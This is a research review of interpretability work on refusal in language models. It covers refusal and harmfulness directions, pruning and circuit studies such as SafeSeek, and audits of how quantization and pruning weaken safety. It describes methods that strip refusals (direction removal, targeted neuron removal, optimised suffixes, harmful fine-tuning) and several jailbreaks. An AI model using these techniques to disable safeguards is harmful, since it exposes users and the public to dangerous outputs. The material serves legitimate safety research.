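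Removing any one of several nearly independent directions reduced refusals. Each direction usually had a weaker effect than the one before, but in Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more together reduced refusals more than removing the difference-in-means direction. This looks more like several mechanisms that each contribute to refusal than a single one.

Removing a direction might stop a model from refusing even if the model never normally uses that direction. To check, researchers optimised prompt suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions and encourage the model to comply. The suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did, so text in the prompt can at least affect the direction.

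Wollschläger and colleagues generated harmful answers by removing the difference-in-means direction, then used those answers as the training targets for every new direction. They may therefore have found several ways to reproduce one effect and missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the model lacks the ability to help or the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety and content-policy refusals resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. But adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. To explain this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many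 separate features, and found a core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal, along with features specific to each kind that mainly shaped its style.

### Recognising harm is a different direction

The difference in means compares harmful requests, which models usually refuse, with harmless ones, which they usually answer, so the resulting direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

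They looked at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat models add formatting tokens after each request. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests without those formatting tokens, which suggested that something about refusing happens at those tokens.

"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" uses a model's mistakes to distinguish how it represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. The paper compares activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the full prompt, which includes the chat template tokens after the request. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to refused harmful requests than to answered harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the answered harmless requests.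 Harmless requests that the model had refused were closer to answered harmless requests at the end of the request and to refused harmful ones at the end of the prompt. The activations thus seem to reflect whether the request is harmful at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second. In Llama-2, the directions taken from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

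Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals alone could not show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The table gives their illustrative examples. For the harmful request, they subtracted the harmfulness direction instead of adding it.

| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
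|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No | No |

The cake example provides little evidence about the refusal direction, since a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". In the more informative bomb example, adding the refusal direction made the model deny that the request was harmful. This makes sense if the direction promotes negative or refusing words, but not if it represents a judgement of harm.

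The separation also helps explain some jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that, in certain kinds, activations at the end of the request still indicated harm while the refusal signal had dropped. A detector built on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. This agrees with the pruning results, in which models that had lost most of their ability to write harmful answers could still recognise harm.

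The harmfulness direction varied more between types of harm than the refusal direction did. This does not necessarily conflict with the 11 directions Joad and colleagues found, because they varied the reason for refusing, not just the type of harm.

However, readings taken at the end of a request may reflect its final token rather than its harmfulness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) extracted a harm direction at the same position in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the request's final token explained the readings along that direction. If harmful examples tend to end without a full stop and harmless ones with one, a direction can separate them by punctuation. This problem affects Zhao and colleagues' clusters more than their steering results, since a direction that captured only punctuation would be unlikely to change an answer about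 harm.

*HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness. It reports that jailbreaks can suppress these directions before the model starts to reply, and proposes a fine-tuning method that links the two.

### Different training, different mechanisms

The same model can also learn to refuse in different ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods each. The methods were imitating good answers, imitating answers that first reasoned about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training. The table gives attack success on StrongREJECT requests, followed by over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

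| Model | Before training | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5%, 6.0% | 34.3%, 59.6% | 6.7%, 42.8% | 1.2%, 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1%, 0.4% | 31.0%, 36.0% | 7.9%, 0.8% | 0.0%, 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3%, 17.2% | 7.4%, 62.4% | 4.3%, 24.0% | 3.8%, 32.0% |

In all three models, the refusal directions from plain imitation and preference training resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. The components involved in refusal also varied with the training method. The researchers copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless requests to measure how much each attention head or MLP block affected refusal. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after plain imitation was a late attention head, which reduced refusal. After training with reasoning, it was a late MLP block, which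 increased refusal, and after preference training the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects with all three methods. Gemma had many components with similar effects after plain imitation or preference training, but only a few strong ones after training with reasoning.

Some of the earlier disagreement about heads and MLPs may therefore reflect how developers trained each model. But Nguyen and colleagues can't attribute all of these differences to the training method. Preference training needs pairs of answers, so they used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, compared with 20,000 for the other two methods. The trained models also differ greatly in how reliably they refuse, which might change the directions and components. The comparison between imitation with and without reasoning is cleaner, although the reasoning gives the model a lot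 more text to learn from.

Steering also affected accuracy differently in different models. Adding the refusal direction to Gemma barely changed its accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions. In Llama trained by plain imitation, accuracy fell from 35.5% to zero. Guessing would score about 25%, so this model was only about 10 points above chance before steering, and a score of zero suggests that steering stopped it from giving usable answers.

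Differences in which components refusal depends on can begin before safety training. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) taught models simple copying tasks and then trained them to refuse one. Refusal came to depend on the components that had mattered most for copying, which varied with the mix of tasks during pretraining. In models pretrained on a balanced mix, the two tasks shared these components, which appears to be why the models also refused the task they were supposed to perform.

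### Is there a safety subspace in the weights?

If safety training changed the weights along only a few special directions, called a safety subspace, developers could protect a model by keeping later training away from them. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reports finding no such subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

They started with the difference between each model's weights before and after alignment. They broke this difference into terms ordered by size, as in low-rank reduction, and took the largest terms as the candidate subspace. Next they trained the aligned model further, either on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay inside the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should preserve the effects of harmful training much better than those of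 maths training.

The table shows results for a subspace that held half of the possible directions. As a control, the researchers picked the same number of terms at random. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the new change kept | Llama-2-7B, maths accuracy | Llama-2-7B, harmfulness | Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
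| None | 0.20 | 1.74 | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Random terms | 0.25 | 2.09 | 0.53 | 1.78 |
| Largest terms | 0.26 | 2.61 | 0.55 | 1.92 |
| All | 0.30 | 3.41 | 0.61 | 2.09 |

The largest terms preserved more of both effects than random terms did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training, useful or harmful, has a strong effect in these directions. That is broadly right, but the effects are less even than they suggest. In Llama-2, the largest terms kept about 52% of the rise in harmfulness, against 21% for random terms, while for maths the figures were roughly 60% and 50%. The subspace in that model seems to have been somewhat more specific to harm, but it did not come close to separating harmful effects from useful ones.

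They also trained on data that was one-fifth harmful, then removed the part of the resulting change that was inside the subspace. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the largest terms lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, but didn't reduce harmfulness any faster.

A safety subspace might exist elsewhere in the weights. To look for one, the researchers compared the main directions in which different kinds of training changed the weights. Their measure of overlap runs from 0, when the two sets of directions are at right angles, to 1, when they span the same space. In a space of 100 dimensions, two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5, while two random planes average 0.02. Alignment training and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if there were a safety subspace, their changes should overlap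 most. Instead, the largest overlap was between maths training and harmful training.

The researchers repeated the work on base models that they had trained only on safe answers, and again found no separate subspace. But that training had not made the models very safe. Llama-2-7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness after this training, down from 4.27, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74. Its weight changes may therefore be weak evidence about well-trained safeguards.

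A similar comparison of activations found that harmful and useful prompts share most of their main directions, which is compatible with a refusal direction. If two sets of activations each have 100 main directions and share 99, their overlap is at least 0.99, but the one that differs could still control refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues agree that steering works within a single model, but dispute the stronger claim that a set of directions encodes only safety and stays the same as training changes the model.

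Sparse pruning results don't depend on that stronger claim. Pruning tests which weights a finished model needs in order to refuse, whereas the subspace test tracks the largest patterns of change during training, each of which combines many weights. If training changes a few crucial weights slightly and millions of others more, the crucial weights will hardly show up in those patterns. Some crucial weights may not have changed at all, since Llama-2-7b-chat refused almost as reliably with its base model's attention weights.

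Wei and colleagues' rank-removal results come closer to conflicting with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings, because they removed directions rather than individual weights and ended most refusals in Llama2-7B-chat with no loss of accuracy. But Wei and colleagues used the model's refusals to choose which directions to remove, and kept what ordinary tasks also used. Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by the size of the training change, without protecting ordinary tasks, so they could easily have missed the directions that Wei and colleagues found.

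The two studies do agree about further training, since Wei and colleagues found that freezing the top safety weights did little to protect refusals. If harmful and useful training change a model along much the same directions, blocking a few of those directions can't stop harmful training without also limiting useful training.

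## What path leads from recognizing harm to refusing?

In most models that researchers have traced, attention layers supply information about whether a request is harmful, and later MLP layers turn it into the opening words of a refusal. The share of the effect that follows this path differs widely between models, and much of the evidence concerns only the first word of a reply.

Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so something in the network has to connect the two. Pruning can show that refusal depends on a certain part of the network, but not what comes before or after it. Removing either a layer that recognizes harm or one that produces "I'm sorry" could end refusals.

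### Following an effect through the network

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two requests, one for the steps to build a bomb and one for the steps to make a cake. The model starts its reply to the first with "I", as in "I am sorry", and its reply to the second with "Here". Researchers run the model on both requests, then run the bomb request again with the output of one part of the model replaced by that part's output from the cake run. If "Here" becomes much more likely, that part carries information that the refusal depends on. Spoofing should be less of a problem than when the output is replaced with zeros, because the model does produce the inserted value on a similar prompt.

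Patching every part separately takes a long time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one calculation of gradients:

(activation on cake − activation on bomb) × gradient of the score.

In this example, the score is the probability of "Here" minus the probability of "I". Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the bomb request and 1 on the cake request, and the gradient is −0.1. Patching the cake activation into the bomb request would raise the score by an estimated (1 − 3) × (−0.1) = 0.2. Like SNIP, this estimate assumes that effects are linear. Yeo and colleagues reduce the error by averaging the gradient over ten points between the two activations.

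A circuit identifies the important parts, their order and the connections between them. To find out whether part A affects refusals through a later part B, researchers can patch A and then restore B's original output. Suppose patching A raises a refusal score from 1 to 5, and restoring B lowers it to 2. Three of the four points of increase depended on the change in B, and the remaining point came from effects of A that don't pass through B.

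Other methods search for a whole circuit, and Yu and colleagues describe two of them. ACDC deletes connections one at a time and keeps each deletion that barely changes the output. Edge pruning trains an on-off switch for every connection.

### Which layers add refusal words?

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 pairs of a base model and its chat version, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion weights.

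Their measure of refusal evidence treats the residual stream at any point as if it were the output of the last layer, and converts it into a score for every token. The evidence is

log(sum of exp(score) over refusing tokens) − log(sum of exp(score) over complying tokens).

This reading is the logarithm of how many times more likely a refusing word is than a complying one. A layer's contribution is the reading just after its update minus the reading just before. If the reading is 0.5 before an attention layer, 0.7 after it and 2.2 after the MLP that follows, attention added 0.2 and the MLP added 1.5. The layers' contributions add up to the total change across the network.

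Some layers might push towards "I" on every prompt. To cancel this out, Weng and colleagues subtracted each layer's average contribution on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They call the result harm-selective refusal writing.

They also trained probes on each layer's update to see how well it distinguished harmful from harmless requests. Averaged over layers, attention updates did better than MLP updates in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in early layers. Adding the early attention updates made harmful and harmless requests easier to tell apart in the residual stream, while adding the MLP updates made almost no difference. But MLPs contributed more than attention to refusal writing in all 18 chat models.

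The measure credits the layer that turns information into words, which may not be the layer that determines whether the model refuses. For example, if a middle layer produces a signal that only a late MLP converts into "Sorry", the measure credits the late MLP.

### What post-training changes

Probes could already read harmfulness in the base models, and they did not become systematically more accurate after post-training (all the training that turns a base model into a chat model). Refusal writing did increase, with the total from MLPs rising in all 18 pairs and the total from attention rising in 12. MLP layers also cancelled one another less, as negative contributions fell from 78% to 32% of the size of the positive ones.

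The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of positive MLP refusal writing in base models and 64% in chat models. An even spread would give about 25%, so the base models showed no overall concentration in late layers.

However, the chat models in this comparison received requests in their usual chat format and the base models did not. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement on six pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain text.

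| Model | Total MLP refusal writing, base and chat | Share from final quarter, base and chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1, 6.2 | 25%, 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9, 14.7 | 72%, 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7, 1.1 | 33%, 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7, 4.7 | 50%, 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0, 5.6 | 21%, 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | -1.7, 7.8 | 20%, 15% |

Total refusal writing in MLPs rose in all six pairs, but the share in late layers rose in only two. This suggests that post-training reliably strengthens refusal writing, while its concentration in late layers seems to depend partly on the chat format. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues observed that models refuse far less without their formatting tokens.

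Weng and colleagues also followed six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models while they reasoned before answering. Harmfulness stayed readable throughout. MLPs wrote refusal only weakly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but the strength of this writing jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, it reached 13.9 at the same point.

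This doesn't show that the models decide only at the end. The measure covers only the next word, and "sorry" is unlikely to come next in the middle of a chain of reasoning, whatever the model has already decided. Weng and colleagues got the same timing with three other word lists, but those also came from the openings of replies.

### Blocking the path

Weng and colleagues tested whether MLPs use what attention supplies, using 100 pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests. While the model processed a harmless request, they replaced the outputs of selected attention layers at the last position before the reply with those from the paired harmful request. They then restored the original outputs of selected MLP layers, most of them later in the network. The table gives results with reasoning off.

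| Model | Share of the effect on refusal evidence blocked | Harmless requests refused out of 100: intact, patched, restored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 11, 24, 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 11, 39, 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 14, 58, 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 29, 29, 31 |

In Gemma, signals from a few attention layers were enough to make the model refuse many harmless requests, and restoring four MLP layers undid nearly all of that effect. Qwen3.5-9B shows almost no sign of the same path.

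The reverse swap had a much smaller effect. With attention outputs from harmless requests, Gemma complied with 22 harmful requests instead of 4, Qwen3-8B with 16 instead of 7, and Llama with 10 instead of 8. Most refusals remained, so the model must be able to get information about harm from other layers or earlier tokens. With reasoning on, swaps in either direction hardly changed behaviour, perhaps because the model could already read the finished reasoning.

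Restoring part of a run to its original state might weaken any patch, so the researchers also restored attention outputs at the same later layers. On 50 new pairs of requests in three models, this blocked between -35% and 19% of the effect (a negative figure means the effect got stronger). Restoring MLPs blocked 27% to 83%. This is good evidence that the effect passes through MLPs in those models.

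The evidence for particular MLP layers is weaker. Restoring randomly chosen later MLP layers blocked 30% to 84% of the effect, compared with 64% to 87% for the selected ones. In Llama, three of the five random layers were also among the selected five, so that comparison is not very informative. Qwen3-8B gives a cleaner test, because its selected layers were about three fifths of the way through the network and the random ones were three of the last four. Restoring the late layers blocked 30% of the effect, while restoring the selected ones blocked 65% to 69%. The last MLPs may therefore add a lot of refusal evidence without being the main place where information about harm affects the outcome.

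### Learning a circuit with switches

In SafeSeek, Yu and colleagues train two sets of on-off switches. One set defines the model that remains after removal, which has to stop refusing harmful requests but otherwise work normally. The other defines a small circuit that has to refuse harmful requests by itself. A further penalty discourages overlap between the two. Each switch is on when an underlying continuous number passes a threshold. Training adjusts that number, but the model always runs with each switch fully on or off.

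Removing 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended nearly all of its refusals. It also raised attack success on AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful tasks, from 7.9% to 81.5%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%.

Yu and colleagues also ran the small circuit alone. In Llama, the circuit contained 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons, and the attack success rate was 0% on both sets of harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit was larger, with 0.87% of heads and 9.1% of neurons, and the attack success rates on the two sets were 2.3% and 7.8%.

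Yu and colleagues treat the removed parts and the isolated circuit as the same thing, but in Llama the isolated circuit has about a tenth as many heads as the removed parts and nearly twice as many neurons. The experiments therefore tested necessity and sufficiency on different sets of parts. The sufficiency test is also easy to pass. It used only harmful requests, so a circuit that gave the same stock refusal to everything, or produced harmless gibberish, would score 0% too. The isolated circuit may be able to write refusals without being able to recognize harm.

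Targeting neurons disrupted safety behaviour more effectively than targeting attention heads. Removing only neurons, 0.32% of them, raised attack success to 96.1%, while a search restricted to heads removed 8.89% of heads and reached only 60.2%. Attention may still play a role, because the neuron search included channels inside attention layers.

The researchers also trained Llama to refuse any request that began with a certain nonsense phrase, then applied SafeSeek to this planted refusal. Removing 0.42% of neurons ended the behaviour and lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.6 points. Removing the 0.32% of neurons behind ordinary refusals lowered the score by 5.5 points. Ordinary refusals appear to share more neurons with the model's other abilities than a recently planted refusal does.

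SafeSeek switches parts of the model on or off, but not the connections between them, so it identifies a set of parts that work together but not the order in which they act.

### Paths between features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + error,

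where each d is a fixed direction called a feature and each a is its strength. Only a few strengths are above zero for any given token, and researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Yeo and colleagues used such features to look for a path from harm to refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction, then used attribution patching to choose the 20 most influential across all layers. They did this separately for seven kinds of harm, producing seven lists. They called the features that appeared on every list refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest harm features.

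They then multiplied the strengths of the harm features by -3 and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. Activity in the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to 100 times as many randomly chosen features lowered it by 5% and 19%. So harm features help activate refusal features, but about half of the refusal features' activity remained, even though multiplying by -3 goes well beyond switching a feature off.

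The search may have missed other harm features, because it covered only features close to the refusal direction and kept only a few of them. The labels are also imprecise, since some of Llama's "refusal" features respond to advertising or to advice about using products safely.

Jailbreaks can interrupt this path at different points. When a reworded harmful request got past Llama, the model's refusal features were 40% less active than for a plainly worded version, but its harm features were only 10% less active. In Gemma, refusal features were 73% less active and harm features 49% less active. Weng and colleagues found that attacks differed in a similar way. Recognition was weakest for ReNeLLM, which disguises a request inside other tasks. Two other attacks left recognition stronger but still produced little refusal writing.

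In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced longer paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They trained a replacement for its MLP layers with 30 million features and added "error nodes" for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. The graph describes the replacement, so they checked their main findings by suppressing features in the real model.

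When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activate features for making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. These request features combine with features that mark a conversation with an assistant and activate general "harmful request" and refusal features, which promote the word "I".

The features for particular dangers respond mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while the "harmful request" features respond mostly in conversations. Very few of the features learned from pretraining text alone were for refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them to a general feature for harmful requests. This agrees with Weng and colleagues' finding that base models already distinguish harmful requests.

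Refusals for lack of knowledge work differently. "Can't answer" features are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the researchers activated "known answer" features on a question about an unknown person, the model stopped apologizing and named a sport at random.

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small part of the mechanism. That figure covers all their prompts, so it doesn't measure the share of refusals explained.

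The graphs also treat the model's attention patterns as fixed. This mattered for a jailbreak that spelled "bomb" with the first letters of four words. The model began to comply, then switched to refusing at the start of its second sentence. When the researchers suppressed the features that mark a new sentence, the model refused more directly if they froze the attention patterns, but kept complying if they let the patterns change. The graph had left out the most important step, which ran through attention.

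### Do circuits and removal experiments agree?

The studies agree most about the opening words of a refusal. When Liu and colleagues removed neurons in late MLPs, refusals mostly turned into warnings. By Weng and colleagues' measure, most refusal writing also happens in late MLPs when chat models read their usual format. Both results are consistent with late MLPs mainly choosing the words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the refusal direction broke down into several features for hedging, polite and apologetic language, and that only the feature that writes the opening word carried the causal effect.

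Whether the model refuses at all seems to depend on earlier layers. Orgad and colleagues could end refusals by pruning a narrow band of layers around or somewhat above the middle of a model. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the MLP layers that blocked most of the effect were in much the same region. This overlap is less surprising because their selection rule favoured the earliest suitable layers, but in Qwen3-8B those layers also outperformed the late ones.

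Studies agree less about attention heads. *Refusal mechanisms*, an early study of Llama-2-7b-chat, found six heads that push the model towards refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones, and Zhou and colleagues ended most of that model's refusals by flattening a single head. Weng and colleagues found that, by their measure, attention contributes little to refusal writing in newer models. A head that passes on information about harm can be necessary for refusing without making "Sorry" more likely by itself, so Zhou and colleagues' result fits an attention-to-MLP path. The six heads fit it less well because they promote refusal directly.

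Removing almost any single attention layer from Phi-3-medium, by contrast, did not noticeably change how often it refused. If many attention layers carry information about harm, as the probes suggest, removing one should have little effect. That would also explain why Gemma still refused most harmful requests after Weng and colleagues replaced the outputs of several attention layers.

Training may change the path as well. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the training method affected whether an attention head or MLP blocks mattered most for Llama-3.1-8B's refusals. The path from attention to MLPs may therefore be common in today's chat models because of how developers train them, and a model trained differently could refuse by another path.

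## Do ordinary pruning and quantization weaken refusals?

Pruning and quantization meant only to save memory sometimes weaken refusals. They have lowered some models' refusal rates by more than 50 percentage points, left others almost unchanged, and made a few models refuse more. The degree of compression predicts the effect poorly at about 4 bits per weight or more.

### What the 2024 studies measured

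Two studies from 2024 suggested that quantization harms a model's safety less than pruning does. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions. They pruned between 10% and 60% of the weights with four methods, including Wanda, and quantized the models to 8 or 4 bits with three others. The quantized models stayed close to the originals in toxicity, bias and general performance, while the pruned models began to differ clearly once around 40% of the weights were removed. Quantizing to 4 bits also saved more memory than the heaviest pruning, 75% compared with 60%.

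The other study, *Decoding Compressed Trust* by Hong and colleagues (2024), measured trustworthiness with an aggregate score. As *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarizes it, moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with heavier compression.

These results are only indirect evidence about refusals. Xu and colleagues tested whether models continue toxic prompts with more toxic text, not whether they decline requests, and Llama-2 without chat training has learned little about refusing. A broken model can also score low on toxicity. When the researchers removed a large share of the weights, smallest first, toxicity scores fell nearly to zero because the model was no longer writing English.

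*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals after pruning. It started from Probe Pruning, an efficiency method that runs a small sample of the input through part of the model, then skips the channels (inputs to a weight matrix) that seem to matter least for that batch of prompts. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless ones written in the same style.

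Patel and colleagues measured how often pruned models failed to refuse, using each unpruned model's behaviour as the standard. With 15% of the channels skipped, the failure rate was 29% in Llama-2-7B-chat and 6% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. With 30% skipped, the rates rose to about a third and 17%. Ordinary pruning can therefore weaken refusals well before the 40% at which Xu and colleagues saw other behaviour change, although Xu and colleagues removed single weights, which are much smaller units than channels.

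### Audits of quantized models

AWQ and GPTQ, two common quantization methods, use calibration data to pick values that disturb the model's outputs less than simple rounding does. Many people who run models on laptops use llama.cpp, a program with file formats such as Q4_K_M. That format takes about 5 bits per weight, including the extra numbers needed to decode the weights.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested quantized copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on 1,067 difficult questions. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, judged whether each reply was safe and agreed with human raters 92% of the time. At 4 bits, QUIK, a method that leaves some influential weights unrounded, was the best for Llama but the worst for Mistral. It kept Llama's share of safe replies at 93% but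 lowered Mistral's from 85% to 76%. The study has since grown to 66 quantized variants and found no method consistently safest, as Kaya (2026) reports in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

Removing the refusal direction from the same Llama model lowered its share of safe replies to 63%, while none of the quantized copies fell below 84%, even at 2 bits. But the judge may have overestimated how safe the 2-bit copies were. Human raters labelled 79% of one such copy's replies safe, compared with the judge's 84%, and set aside another 6% as gibberish or repetition.

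*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger effects. In its main comparison, 4-bit AWQ raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3% to 42.4%, but the 0.3% was measured with default sampling settings and the 42.4% with altered settings meant to weaken refusals. With those altered settings, the full-precision model answered 25.1% of harmful requests, so quantization added about 17 points. Across six altered settings, quantization added between 4.5 and 17.3 points.

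The 8-bit copy's attack success rate was 39.1%, nearly as bad as the 4-bit copy's. This is odd because 8 bits allow 256 values instead of 16, which makes the rounding steps about 17 times smaller over the same range. Something besides the size of the rounding errors probably contributed.

Chen and colleagues also tested methods that train the model as part of quantization. When they used one of these, AQLM, to quantize Llama-2 to 4 bits, the attack success rate was 18.5% with harmless chat as the calibration data and 77.4% with ten harmful examples. Most of that difference comes from the training. Llama-2 at full precision reached 50.0% after training on ten harmful examples, and with 100 examples the full-precision and quantized models were almost equal, at 80.3% and 81.9%.

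Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether developers could skip safety tests if a quantized model still wrote good text. Kadadekar compared 45 quantized copies of six models (1 to 7 billion weights) with the most precise available version of each model. In nine copies, refusals fell by at least 10 points while a standard measure of text quality fell by no more than 2. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. In the most extreme case, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5.

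The llama.cpp formats did much better. As scored by a model judge, no Q4_K_M copy's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points, although one of the six still failed Kadadekar's full set of checks. But some of the gap between the formats may come from the software, because the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran on different software from the llama.cpp ones, and rounding would not normally improve a model's writing by 8 points.

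Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, mainly by rounding weights to the nearest 4-bit value. When the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were prefilled, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% before rounding. Llama-3.2-3B did not change on that test. Without the prefilled opening, it answered 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

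Prasad and Pal (2026) varied quantization together with sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Kaya cites their study among those that found either little change at 4 bits or more refusals in some models.

The table gives changes in percentage points, as each study measured them. Because the tests differ, the sizes are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Compression | Models | Effect on refusals or safety |
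|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Quantization, 8 or 4 bits | Llama-2, Tülu-2 | Toxicity and bias mostly unchanged |
| Xu and colleagues | Pruning, 10% to 60% of weights | Llama-2, Tülu-2 | Clear changes from about 40% |
| Patel and colleagues | Pruning, 30% of channels | Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B | Weaker in both |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | AWQ, 4 bits | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Weaker by 3.6 and 1.7 |
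| Kharinaev and colleagues | QUIK, 4 bits | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Unchanged; weaker by 8.4 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | AQLM, 2 bits | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Weaker by 4.0 and 6.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | AWQ, 4 bits | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B | Weaker by up to 17.3 and 7.5 |
| Kadadekar | Q4_K_M, about 5 bits | Six models | Changes of at most 2.7 |
| Kadadekar | Q2_K, the lowest llama.cpp precision tested | Six models | Changes of up to 16.4 |
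| Kadadekar | AWQ and GPTQ, 4 bits | Five and six models | Weaker in most, with changes of up to 56.8 and 51.4 |
| Kaya | Nearest value, 4 bits | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled reply | Weaker by 6.2 |
| Kaya | Nearest value, 4 bits | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | Stronger by 10.3 |
| Kaya | Q4_K_M, about 5 bits | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | No significant change |

Quantization weakens safety most clearly at very low precision. At 2 bits, it usually weakens refusals or makes replies less safe, and it often degrades the rest of the model too. At 4 bits, some results show safety getting worse and others show it improving.

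### Why the audits disagree

Two of these audits tested Llama-3.2-3B and got nearly opposite results. Kadadekar found that its refusals fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 points with GPTQ. In Kaya's tests, AWQ made no significant difference, and with GPTQ the share of jailbreak prompts the model answered fell by 5.2 points.

The two audits used methods with the same names but tested different compressed copies. The researchers made their copies with different software, and two programs can round the same model differently. A conversion can also fail. Kaya excluded a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B because it was badly broken, and a less obvious failure could easily be mistaken for an effect of quantization on safety. Kaya also found that copies with the same number of bits per weight differed in whether their refusals changed. Comparisons with matched perturbations suggest that the pattern of rounding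 errors matters more than their size.

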